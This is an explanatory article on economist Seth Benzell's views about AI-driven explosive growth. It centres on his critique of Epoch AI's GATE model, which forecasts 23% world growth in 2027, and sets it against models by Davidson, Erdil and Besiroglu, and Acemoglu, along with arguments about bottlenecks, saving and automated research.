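# Seth Benzell's views on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth

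## The case for explosive growth and the case for a small effect

Seth Benzell is an economist who studies what automation does to output, wages and saving. He is an assistant professor of management science at Chapman University in California. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Seth Gordon Benzell*, he studied economics, physics and mathematics at Tulane University and earned his doctorate in economics at Boston University in 2016 under Laurence Kotlikoff. He worked at MIT before moving to Chapman. With Kotlikoff and others, he has built models of how a wave of automation affects successive generations of workers and retirees.

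Since late 2024 Benzell has hosted the podcast *Justified Posteriors* with Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University. The title comes from Bayesian statistics, where a "prior" is a belief held before seeing evidence and a "posterior" is the belief afterwards. The hosts usually pick one paper, say how likely they think its main claim is, discuss it, and then say whether their beliefs have changed. Because they often answer in percentages, the show is a good record of what Benzell thinks.

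The podcast has returned to the claim that AI will cause explosive growth. Most people in this debate use the definition from Tom Davidson, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines it as growth of 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Gross world product has grown about 3% a year since 1900. At 30% a year, the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23, and after ten years it would be almost 14 times larger instead of a third larger. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven.

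### How replacing labour could speed up growth

Davidson's argument depends on which inputs an economy can buy more of. A richer society buys more machines and research, so it ends up with more capital and more ideas. For most of history, higher output also led to a larger population. A better farming method fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas made it possible to feed even more. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took roughly 3,000 years to double, and by 1900 it took 20 to 30 years.

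The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more workers. Growth in output per person in the leading economies has since stayed at about 2% a year. Davidson illustrates the limit with laptops. A billion good laptops given to the people who can best use them would raise output, but after ten billion the next billion would add very little, because each one needs a person to use it. An AI system that could do anything a person does with a laptop would remove that limit. The loop would then resume, because output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and more ideas.

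Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into two equations. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their first equation describes production and their second describes how research adds to productivity:

Y = A × K^β

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Y is output. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs, and here it stands for the stock of useful ideas. K is capital, which includes the computers that run AI workers, so the equation has no separate term for labour. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital. In the second equation, dA/dt is the speed at which A changes, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of productivity, and ∝ means "is proportional to". I is research spending, λ measures how much extra spending speeds research up, and the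 exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the stock of ideas grows.

Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research budget. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β. The extra research speeds up the growth of A until new ideas become so hard to find that progress slows to its old pace, and by then A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Together they multiply output by 2^(β + λ/φ). If β + λ/φ is greater than one, doubling the inputs more than doubles output. That funds an even larger increase in inputs next time, so the growth rate rises.

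Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American productivity. The economy therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68. When people do the work and their number is fixed, β is about 0.3, the usual exponent on capital, so β + λ/φ is well below one. If AI can do all the work, β should be close to one, since twice as many factories with twice as many AI workers ought to make about twice as much. Most of the disagreement over explosive growth is about whether a real economy would work this way.

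The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites a study by Michael Kremer of five regions long isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the loop predicts. But the study covers only five regions, and the output figures for early periods are very uncertain. Other economists explain the Industrial Revolution as a single change in how people produced things, and their theories give much less reason to expect a second acceleration.

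Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with a central estimate of about 25% that he called unstable. He got the 10% by combining a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time with a more than one in three chance that explosive growth follows. He thought stagnation was more likely, with a central estimate of around 40% that the world economy would slow until it doubled only about every 50 years.

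Experts surveyed about growth to 2100 were even further from expecting an explosion. The longer version of the study, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), reports that all of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average over that period. Davidson gives the survey limited weight because his impression was that the experts did not specialise in such forecasts, and because they saw only twentieth-century data and were not asked about extreme outcomes.

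Erdil and Besiroglu add an argument that needs no new ideas at all. If firms can build AI workers the way they build machines, the workforce can grow very quickly on investment alone. In their model, growth passes 30% a year when

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the computing needed to do one person's work and s is the saving rate, the share of income that society invests. They put c at about $15,000, from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and the hardware prices of the time. The saving rate then has to be about 20%, which Western countries have managed in the past.

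The result is fragile, though. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is within the estimated range, c rises to $150,000 and society would have to invest its entire income. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. But the price of hardware was halving about every two and a half years, so the condition gets easier to meet the later capable AI arrives. Benzell is most interested in the saving rate. According to his Stanford profile, in a world where AI and robots can do anything, "the most important growth policy is national savings policy."

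Even partial automation could produce a burst of growth. Suppose AI makes most tasks almost free and people still do a fraction f of them. How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the tasks people still do become a bottleneck. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, rewritten in terms of σ, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). That is a hundredfold increase if f is a tenth and σ is 0.5, and an eightfold increase if f is a quarter and σ is a third.

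The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise works out to 58% a year over ten years, or about 12% a year over 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments, partly because it assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour. They estimated that all the world's computers at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### What could hold growth back

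Davidson lists several ways the argument could fail, and considers an unforeseen bottleneck one of the strongest objections. For example, mining and transporting raw materials might be hard to speed up, or scientific progress might depend on experiments that take years no matter how clever the experimenter is.

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections and ask of each how likely it is to prevent explosive growth on its own. They rate five as "unlikely" to do so:

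- regulation
- shortages of inputs such as land and energy
- slow automation
- failure to make AI systems reliably do what people want
- official statistics that miss the growth

They rate the other four "very unlikely": that research proves harder than expected, that people prefer goods and services from other people, that earlier technologies such as electricity never sped up growth, and that the laws of physics impose a ceiling.

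On regulation, they expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because countries that hold back would give up both wealth and military strength. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated both bans. The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology inside one country. It is less relevant to a government restricting AI in its own hospitals and courts, a possibility they also consider.

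On land and energy, they calculate that the world could expand its use of each about a hundredfold or more before running out. That leaves room for explosive growth, but only for a short time. At 30% a year, an economy that used resources no more efficiently than today's would exhaust a hundredfold margin in under 18 years. For physical capital, they use China as a comparison. Its output grew by about 10% a year for long stretches and by about 15% in the best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to sustain 30% a year, twice China's best rate.

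They find slow automation a more compelling objection than most. If physical work takes decades longer to automate than office work, growth might never reach 30% in any one year, even if the total gain is enormous. They answer that automating the last tasks adds the most value, because each one removes a bottleneck on other work, so growth would come late and suddenly. This holds only if AI eventually automates those last tasks.

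They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI comes to automate nearly everything people do. They think odds below 20% are unreasonably low in that case, but they warn against high confidence either way, because the prediction relies on applying growth models to conditions no economy has ever been in. Economists and AI researchers have since argued about explosive growth on the terms set by Davidson's work and theirs.

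### How the effect could be under 1% in ten years

The best-known estimate of a small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he treats the economy as a list of tasks and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them over ten years. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

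Acemoglu's share is about 4.6%. He starts from estimates that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. His average saving is about 14.4%. Early trials of AI writing and customer-service tools suggested that workers using them saved around 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks in question. The estimate is then

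4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

For every $100 the economy spends, about $4.60 goes on tasks that AI takes over or assists, and AI saves about 66 cents of that. The whole gain in TFP over ten years is therefore about 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because higher productivity attracts investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives Acemoglu's estimate of the increase in American GDP as under 2% over the decade.

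The table adds Acemoglu's TFP gain to ordinary growth of 3% a year, to show how far apart the two views are.

| Scenario | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23.4 years | 134 |
| 3% a year plus Acemoglu's gain | 23.0 years | 135 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Acemoglu's estimate is small because he assumes that most of the tasks AI could affect will stay unprofitable to automate for the whole decade, and that the savings will match those in trials of early language models, which were far less capable than today's systems. He also assumes that AI will make existing work cheaper but will not speed up science or lead to valuable new products. He does discuss new tasks that AI might create, but warns that some, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, could do more harm than good.

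Better inputs would raise the figure without closing the gap. Doubling both the share of tasks and the saving gives about 2.6% over ten years, and quadrupling both gives about 11%, or roughly 1% a year. The formula leaves out feedback in which a gain in one year leads to more workers or more ideas in the next. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), limits the method to cases where AI cuts costs or raises productivity task by task. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it is of little use for an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. Davidson mostly asks what would happen once such an economy existed, at any time before 2100. Acemoglu and Davidson could both be right if AI's effect is small over the next ten years and full automation comes later.

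More recent proponents of a small effect concede much more about the technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by the growth economist Charles Jones, who accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to do so, but still expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

Benzell does not appear to have published a separate review of Davidson's report or of Erdil and Besiroglu's. His closest written work is *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (Benzell 2023), which reviews a 2019 chapter that Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones on whether automation could make growth accelerate without limit. He gave the chapter 80 out of 100. His fullest response to the explosive-growth school is a podcast episode, Justified Posteriors' *Techno-prophets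 try macroeconomics*, about GATE, a model of AI and growth that Epoch AI released in 2025. Erdil and Besiroglu are among its authors, and Benzell gave them comments while they were building it.

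## Why he rejected a forecast of 23% growth in 2027

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations of the GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model in *GATE*. Epoch AI put a version online where anyone can change the settings and see how growth responds. On the default settings, the model forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027.

Benzell and Fradkin discussed the model on Justified Posteriors in May 2025. Benzell put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand, both before and after they discussed the paper. (The hosts sometimes say 27% when they mean 23%.) His objection was more about economics than technology. He thought there was some chance of an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid improvement in AI, within a few years, but he did not believe it could raise world output by nearly a quarter in 2027.

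### How GATE turns computing power into growth

The first of the model's three parts covers investment in effective compute. Society can buy more chips or pay for research into better chips or better algorithms. Better algorithms help every chip already in use, while better chip designs only help new chips. When the simulation starts in 2025, the computing power a dollar buys grows by 27.5% a year and the efficiency of algorithms by 70% a year. Progress slows as each approaches its limit, and costs rise steeply if the economy adds chips too quickly.

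The second part converts effective compute into automation. Training a larger model widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running finished models supplies AI workers to do them. Epoch measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^25. On the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, and it can do all of them at 10^36.5. Between those points,

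share of tasks automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

where C is effective training compute and log C is its power of ten. Each tenfold increase in C automates about another 15% of tasks. Benzell calls the curve a sigmoid, or S-shape, though it is really a flat line, a straight ramp and another flat line.

The ramp starts sooner than those numbers imply, because running a model for longer on each problem can replace some training. By default, this counts as up to about 300 times more training compute. On that basis, the ramp starts at only about 200 times the training compute of the largest model of early 2025.

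Benzell said he had no idea where the starting figure of 10% came from. The *GATE* paper gives two grounds for it, neither of which measures the share of tasks that AI can do. One is the share of world output spent on computing, which implies about 10% in the model. The other is a study in which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found a net change of roughly 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

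The number of AI workers on a task is the computing power used to run them, divided by the amount needed to match one person. Epoch puts that amount at 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. It took the first figure from early software for reading printed characters and the second from an estimate of how much the human brain computes. The world starts with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which would supply ten trillion workers for the easiest tasks but only 10,000 for the hardest.

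The third part is a standard growth model. On the default settings, output is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T is the amount of work that people and AI workers do across all tasks, K is capital other than AI computing, and A is TFP, which stays constant. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and the various kinds of investment to maximize a typical household's lifetime welfare. As automation spreads, the loop that Davidson described starts again.

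The early boom is largely due to this planner, who knows that full automation is coming and spends heavily to reach it. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the major AI firms spent around $200 billion in 2024. Potlogea and Ho also found that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

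### Why he thought it was almost impossible

Benzell joked that the easiest way to get 23% growth in 2027 would be to destroy a lot of the economy in 2026. Fradkin worried about housing, clinical trials and patients' willingness to let robots operate on them, but Benzell saw a more basic problem. For the world economy to grow by 23%, the average sector has to grow by 23%, and that average includes mining ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa and low-skilled cleaning in India. If half the economy kept growing at 3%, the other half would have to grow by 43%.

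He admitted that this was a loose way of putting it. The many miners and cleaners in poor countries earn so little that they hardly affect world output. But the argument also applies to builders, nurses and lorry drivers in rich countries, whose work makes up far more of world output.

Automating physical work also takes equipment that does not exist yet. Benzell said it was physically impossible to automate all jobs by 2027, and that full automation would mean replacing today's capital with a completely different system. In *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, Epoch AI acknowledges that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, though in practice many tasks would need robots or other equipment.

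His third reason was that reinvestment takes time, because the economy has to build the extra computers and machines before they can raise output. Benzell therefore expects growth to be faster late in automation than at the beginning, and he thought 2027 was too soon for the feedback to have much effect.

### The remote-work calculation

Benzell then looked for assumptions that would justify the forecast. He imagined that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any non-physical work, arrived the next day. At first, it could only take over work that needed no new equipment. He assumed this was the work people can do remotely, and put it at 25% of the total, which is generous for a world with so many farmers, miners and cleaners. Even if AI took over all of it, he could not see how growth would reach the forecast. He said he was using Acemoglu's method, but he did not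 finish the calculation.

The rest of the arithmetic here is an illustration and not Benzell's. Workers receive about two-thirds of all income, so if remote workers earn average wages, their pay comes to

25% × 2/3 ≈ 17%

of the economy. If AI did their work for nothing, the economy would save that 17% and could produce about 17% more. The gain would come only once, and it would still fall short of 23%.

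This shortcut is accurate only for small changes, and automating a quarter of all work is a large one. A fuller calculation gives a higher number. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, those jobs would have a third more people. If AI also expanded remote work by a third, output would rise by about 21% with the same buildings and machines. GATE's default settings also let extra remote work make up for some of the shortage elsewhere. Under those settings, an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise output by about 60%.

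The size of the remote sector does not by itself rule out 23% growth. The stronger objection is how much would have to change in a single year. GATE starts with 3.6 billion workers, and a quarter of them, 900 million people, would have to find equally valuable work while their old employers reorganised around AI. If they stayed unemployed instead, output per worker would jump but total output might barely change.

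Benzell could think of one other way growth could reach 20%. Digital services might become something like 80% better in a year, and GDP might somehow capture the improvement, though he said it is not good at capturing such things. Part of his reason for not putting the probability at zero was that economists looking back in a hundred years might decide that life had improved much faster than the statistics showed. But working through the scenario left him "a little bit anti-persuaded", and he kept his estimate at one in a thousand.

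### The most pessimistic settings

Benzell also tried the online version. The timing of full automation depends most on the training compute it requires, which users can raise from the default of 10^36.5 FLOP to a maximum of 10^41, about 30,000 times as much. With the most pessimistic settings the site would accept, he still got world growth of about 10% in 2030. He complained that a model should allow for a future without takeoff, even if its builders think takeoff is most likely.

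Epoch's definition of the ramp helps to explain his result. The ramp's width is a fixed fraction of the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest training run in 2025 and the compute needed for full automation. Raising that requirement to 10^41 lengthens the ramp and makes full automation come much later. But the ramp's starting point only moves from about 10^30.6 to 10^32.6, so the first wave of automation needs only 100 times as much compute as before.

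Fradkin changed the width instead. When he cut the fraction from 55% to 40%, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that the results depended so much on a number nobody knows. Epoch says in its paper that it has only weak evidence for this setting.

Benzell's complaint is fair for the default model, in which AI can eventually do every task. But Epoch AI's documentation describes an optional feature for investors' beliefs about how far automation can go. If the highest share they consider possible is 80%, AI never automates more than 80% of tasks. A user could weaken the boom this way, though they would have to know to look for the option.

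### What he thought the model was good for

Benzell still took the project seriously and considered it a big step in the right direction. He said he had not seen other economics papers with a careful treatment of the difference between computing power for training AI and for running it. The distinction matters because a lab pays only once to train a model, but must pay for each additional AI worker it runs.

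He also liked the idea of treating computing power as a number of AI workers, and it was probably he who called GATE's method of counting them the best version he had seen. The remark appears under Fradkin's name in the transcript, but Fradkin then replies to it.

He was less happy with how GATE handles training compute. The model has one planner and one continuous training run, but in reality several competing companies train similar models. Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five, for the five leading labs, though he conceded that this might only delay the predicted growth by a year because compute was growing so quickly. He was more concerned about the curve relating compute to automation, which he thought Epoch had simply assumed. He wished Epoch had put more thought into it, since the rest of the model depends on it.

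He also had objections about how easily one task can replace another, how people save, and the absence of new technology outside AI. His case against the 2027 forecast doesn't depend on these objections, which matter more for growth over several decades.

He concluded that GATE was a poor tool for prediction. He called its short-run results absurd and said its results after full automation meant little. He had started out 90% confident that a model like this would be useful for scenario planning, which explores what might happen under different assumptions. He gave no updated percentage, but said it was not yet a practical tool. To make it one, he wanted controls for government policies, such as occupational licensing, safety checks that slow development, and taxes and spending.

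Fradkin suggested a third use for the model, as a bridge between technologists and economists, and Benzell agreed. Both groups can put their numbers into one model and see what those numbers imply together. If the result is 23% growth in two years, either an explosion is coming or some of the numbers are wrong. Benzell said Besiroglu and his colleagues drew the first conclusion, and that he leaned towards the second.

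### Epoch's answer and the latest forecasts

Epoch AI did not present the 23% as its own forecast. In its documentation, it describes the model's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, and recommends using the model to study the general dynamics of automation, not to get exact figures. A month after the podcast, Potlogea and Ho called 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", so they and Benzell both rejected the number itself.

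They disagreed about what to learn from it. Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's forecasts less extreme with three optional features. The first makes research less rewarding for the companies that pay for it, the second makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving to new tasks. With all three switched on, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that it is hard to justify being very confident that explosive growth is impossible. Their example of an extreme sceptic is someone who gives it less than a 1% chance by the end of the century. Benzell's estimate of one in a thousand was for a single year less than two years away, so it does not make him an extreme sceptic in that sense.

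Fradkin said that many people at Epoch expected a takeoff over something like 30 years, and that Epoch's own podcast had discussed timelines much longer than two years. Benzell replied that this was not what he had heard from Besiroglu. About a year after GATE's release, Epoch AI described it as a complex model with more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method, and optional features that could make it especially unstable.

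Official forecasters expect close to ordinary growth in 2027. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund projected world economic growth of 3.4% for 2027, according to Nordqvist's *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (2026). In December the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). GATE's default figure of 23% is about seven times as high. GATE starts with a world economy of $110 trillion, so 23% growth would add about $25 trillion in a year, compared with less than $4 trillion under the official forecasts.

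Forecasters rarely predict sudden breaks from trend, so these projections are weak evidence about the 2030s. They are a better guide to 2027, because the OECD published its figure less than a month before the year began. They also suggest how slowly new technology can affect output. The OECD credits the AI investment boom with supporting growth, and thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. But it found that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganise their work around it.

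## Bottlenecks, saving and automated research

Benzell's other objections to GATE concern the decades after 2027. If AI learns to do a large share of the world's work, growth could keep accelerating or level off, depending on how much the economy still needs things AI cannot supply, how much of the extra income people invest, and whether AI also speeds up research.

### The tasks that are hardest to replace

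GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks in the economy, which Benzell thought was absurd. On Justified Posteriors he said he would not know how to start estimating how well trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus. Some tasks are useful on their own, like recording a podcast without making a transcript, but a barber who washes a customer's hair and never cuts it has produced very little. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists make this simplification all the time. Benzell noted that the framework Epoch borrowed from Acemoglu and Restrepo allows a different elasticity in each industry.

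The choice of number matters a great deal. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks, one unit of each, and the standard formula for combining them:

Y = (½ × x₁^ρ + ½ × x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is one, output is the square root of x₁ × x₂. Suppose AI makes the first task 100 times more abundant and leaves the second unchanged. The last column assumes that each task earns what it adds to output.

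| Elasticity | Output (before = 1) | Most that output could ever reach | First task's share of income (before = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 91% |

Benzell advised people using GATE to choose a low elasticity. He thinks most pairs of tasks substitute for each other fairly well, but a few poor substitutes hold the economy back. A variation on the example shows that even a small share of work can limit output. If the task AI cannot do has a weight of only 10% and the elasticity is 0.2, an unlimited supply of everything else would raise output by less than 80%. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in everything else would raise it about 83-fold.

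Fradkin made the opposing point that AI might take over every task in one production process long before it can do every task in the economy. A factory that needs no workers can expand without hiring, even if hospitals and building sites still need people.

### A scarce human input

GATE does allow for an input in fixed supply, which Benzell took to be something like land or energy. But its share of income stays the same however scarce it becomes. He suggested making it a strong complement to everything else, as he and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had done in "Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius". Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, a later draft of that paper, call the scarce input B. Their production function has three inputs:

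Y = F(K, L, B)

K is ordinary capital and L is ordinary labour. Digital technology can make both more abundant, but it cannot duplicate B. They mainly interpret B as the work of exceptional people who have new ideas, pick out the good ones or run businesses unusually well. It could also be know-how that a company builds up slowly, or what they call "virtual real estate", such as being the social network that everyone already uses.

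Their main result is that if capital and labour depend strongly enough on B, making either of them more abundant lowers what it earns. The first row of the table illustrates this if the first task stands for ordinary labour and capital together and the second for B. Output doubles, but the total income of ordinary workers and investors falls by 96%, while the owners of B earn almost four times as much as before.

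They wanted to explain why wages, interest rates and productivity growth had all been weak while computers became a million times more powerful. This is hard to explain with only two inputs, because firms that borrow to buy robots should push up interest rates. In American tax data, they found that a "superstar" group stayed at about 3% of workers while its share of national income almost doubled between 1980 and 2016.

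This fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Their estimate of B's total income also includes money that goes to neither ordinary workers nor ordinary capital. Some of that could be profit from weak competition. They discuss work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who prefer the explanation that economists are mismeasuring the return on capital.

The theory also requires that AI remain unable to replace B. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes the opposite, that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but computing power drives growth from then on.

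Benzell has largely accepted this point. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, an interview with the University of Virginia economist, Benzell recalled that Halperin had persuaded him that AI would be a big deal in a world with a scarce human input, or one where AI does 60% of jobs, but that this is not the world Halperin was writing about, where the economy grows by 30% a year. The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that partial automation will cause explosive growth, but it has much less force against the view that AI and robots will do everything.

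### Who gets the income and whether they save it

Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on full automation, conclude that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. But somebody has to buy the machines, and Benzell thinks economists and technologists give too little attention to who will pay for them.

If output is proportional to capital, the economy grows as fast as its capital stock:

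growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and 5% of capital wears out annually. If society saves 30% of its income, the economy grows by 10% a year. At 20% it grows by 5%, and at 10% it doesn't grow at all. Explosive growth of 30% a year would take a saving rate of 70%, or machines three and a half times as productive with a saving rate of 20%. Better technology may not raise growth if people save less. If output per dollar of capital doubles but the saving rate falls from 30% to 15%, growth is still 10%.

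Benzell argues that automation could change the saving rate by changing who receives income. With full automation, the two-thirds of income that now goes to workers would go to the owners of capital, which he called the most massive shift in who makes money of all time. If those owners spend more of each extra dollar than workers do, saving falls. GATE has only one household, which receives both wage and capital income, so the shift doesn't affect the saving rate in that model.

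Benzell had raised this with Besiroglu over lunch about a year before the podcast, and told him to let users set the saving rate themselves. As far as Benzell could see, the household's preferences did little in the model except determine saving, in a confusing and unrealistic way. If users set the rate directly, they could try out findings from different research on whether saving will rise or fall, including Benzell's own. They could also account for government policy, since a government that runs huge deficits lowers national saving.

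The research he had in mind includes "Robots Are Us", which he wrote with Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. He explained its mechanism in *Alex Imas*, an episode with the University of Chicago behavioural economist. Young people work and save for retirement. Old people own the capital and spend their savings before they die. When automation moves income from wages to capital, the old have more to spend and the young have less to save.

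Better machines could make later generations poorer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that output is 100, wages are 60, and the young save half their wages, which gives the next generation 30 units of capital. A new kind of robot then raises output to 110 but cuts wages to 40. The young now save only 20, so the next generation has a third less capital. If each unit still produces as much as it did when the robots arrived, output falls to about 73. The people who were old when the robots arrived do very well, but everyone after them is worse off.

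Benzell took the idea from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, about a society that has advanced robots and is still poor. Its people live in a vast underground city, mostly on welfare, and riot when a robot threatens a job in a shoe shop. Benzell attributes their poverty to impatience. They have one robot for every hundred people, but could have had a hundred robots each if they had saved more.

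In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas compares this model with one in which the danger is too much saving. In the second model, workers lose their wages and the rich already have everything they want, so firms cannot sell what they make and cut production. This decline also requires that interest rates cannot fall far enough and that governments and central banks fail to respond. Imas and Benzell agreed that neither kind of decline was likely, though Benzell said he would bet on too little saving over too much.

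Imas cited research suggesting that rich people, who own most of the capital, spend less of any extra income than workers do. If so, automation would raise saving and speed up growth by shifting income to the rich. Benzell answered that this research compares different people at one moment, while over a lifetime people save when young and spend when old. Fradkin objected that many rich old people spend little of their wealth and leave the rest to their families. Benzell thought most families do eventually spend it, but over several generations. He may be right, but such gradual spending slows growth much less than retirees spending everything they have.

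Imas's main criticism was that the decline in "Robots Are Us" happens only within a narrow range, and that saving slightly more or less leads to a very different outcome. Benzell conceded that the decline requires robots productive enough to draw investment away from the tools people work with, but not so productive that the extra output makes up for lower saving.

He also conceded that a single patient group could undo the result. When everyone else spends, interest rates are high, so a university endowment or the Catholic Church could keep reinvesting until it owned most of the economy. On another episode of Justified Posteriors, he said that the economist Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the review, makes the same point about countries. If most of the world saves too little, one country will accumulate capital and eventually overwhelm the rest.

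This could take decades. If a group starts with 1% of the world's capital and its holdings grow by 10% a year while everyone else's stay the same, it needs about 48 years to own half. Low saving is therefore a better argument for a delay of decades than for a permanent end to growth. Such a delay would still count strongly against predictions of an explosion soon after AI becomes capable enough.

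### When AI does the research

GATE holds total factor productivity constant by default, so its long-run forecasts could be too low. Fradkin complained that the model's economy automates everything but never uses AI to invent anything, and said the model was in one sense not optimistic enough. Benzell agreed, adding that economists who study AI as automation tend to miss how useful it is for tasks that machines already do. In Fradkin's example, AI decides when to turn a warehouse's heating and cooling on and off, which lowers the building's running costs without replacing a worker.

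Benzell also doubted that money alone could speed up research, as it can in GATE, because progress might depend on a small number of geniuses. Fradkin thought there was plenty of talent left, though it was hard to persuade people to switch to AI work. If AI could do the research itself, neither a shortage of geniuses nor the difficulty of recruiting people would matter much.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) works out how much research AI would have to do for growth to become explosive. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report framed this debate, wrote the paper with Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek. They treat software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy as separate areas of research, because ideas get harder to find much faster in some areas than in others.

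One can measure how fast ideas get harder to find by dividing the growth rate of the number of researchers by the growth rate of what they achieve. Hardware has improved by about 40% a year for half a century, while the number of hardware researchers has grown by about 8% a year, so the ratio for hardware is 0.2. The ratio is about 1 for software and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The latter is close to the reciprocal of Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32.

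In a simplified feedback loop with only hardware, if chips become 10% better, researchers need 2% more effort to keep the same pace of progress. But better chips can run 10% more AI researchers. If AI does a fifth of the research, that adds about 2% to the total effort, which is just enough. If AI does more than a fifth, progress speeds up. In software, AI would have to do all the research to keep the pace steady, and in the economy as a whole, progress would slow even then.

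Each area also helps the others. Better software allows the same chips to run more AI workers, and some of those workers can design better chips. Higher output pays for more of both. Davidson and his co-authors put these effects into a matrix, a grid of numbers for how strongly progress in each area contributes to progress in every other. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which an improvement grows in each round of feedback. If it is above one, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes.

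In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating just 13% of tasks in every area would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. The hardware example helps explain why 5% can be enough. Full automation brings software research right up to the threshold, so a little automation in other areas is enough to cross it.

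Benzell summed up the idea as "If you fish fast enough, you can outrun fishing out." But he doubted that anyone could use today's numbers to predict such an extreme future, because the economy would become very strange very quickly once growth took off, and the numbers would probably change too. Halperin agreed completely. He regards models like this one as fables written in mathematics, good for checking whether an idea is consistent, but he would not rely on them to determine which side of the threshold the economy is on.

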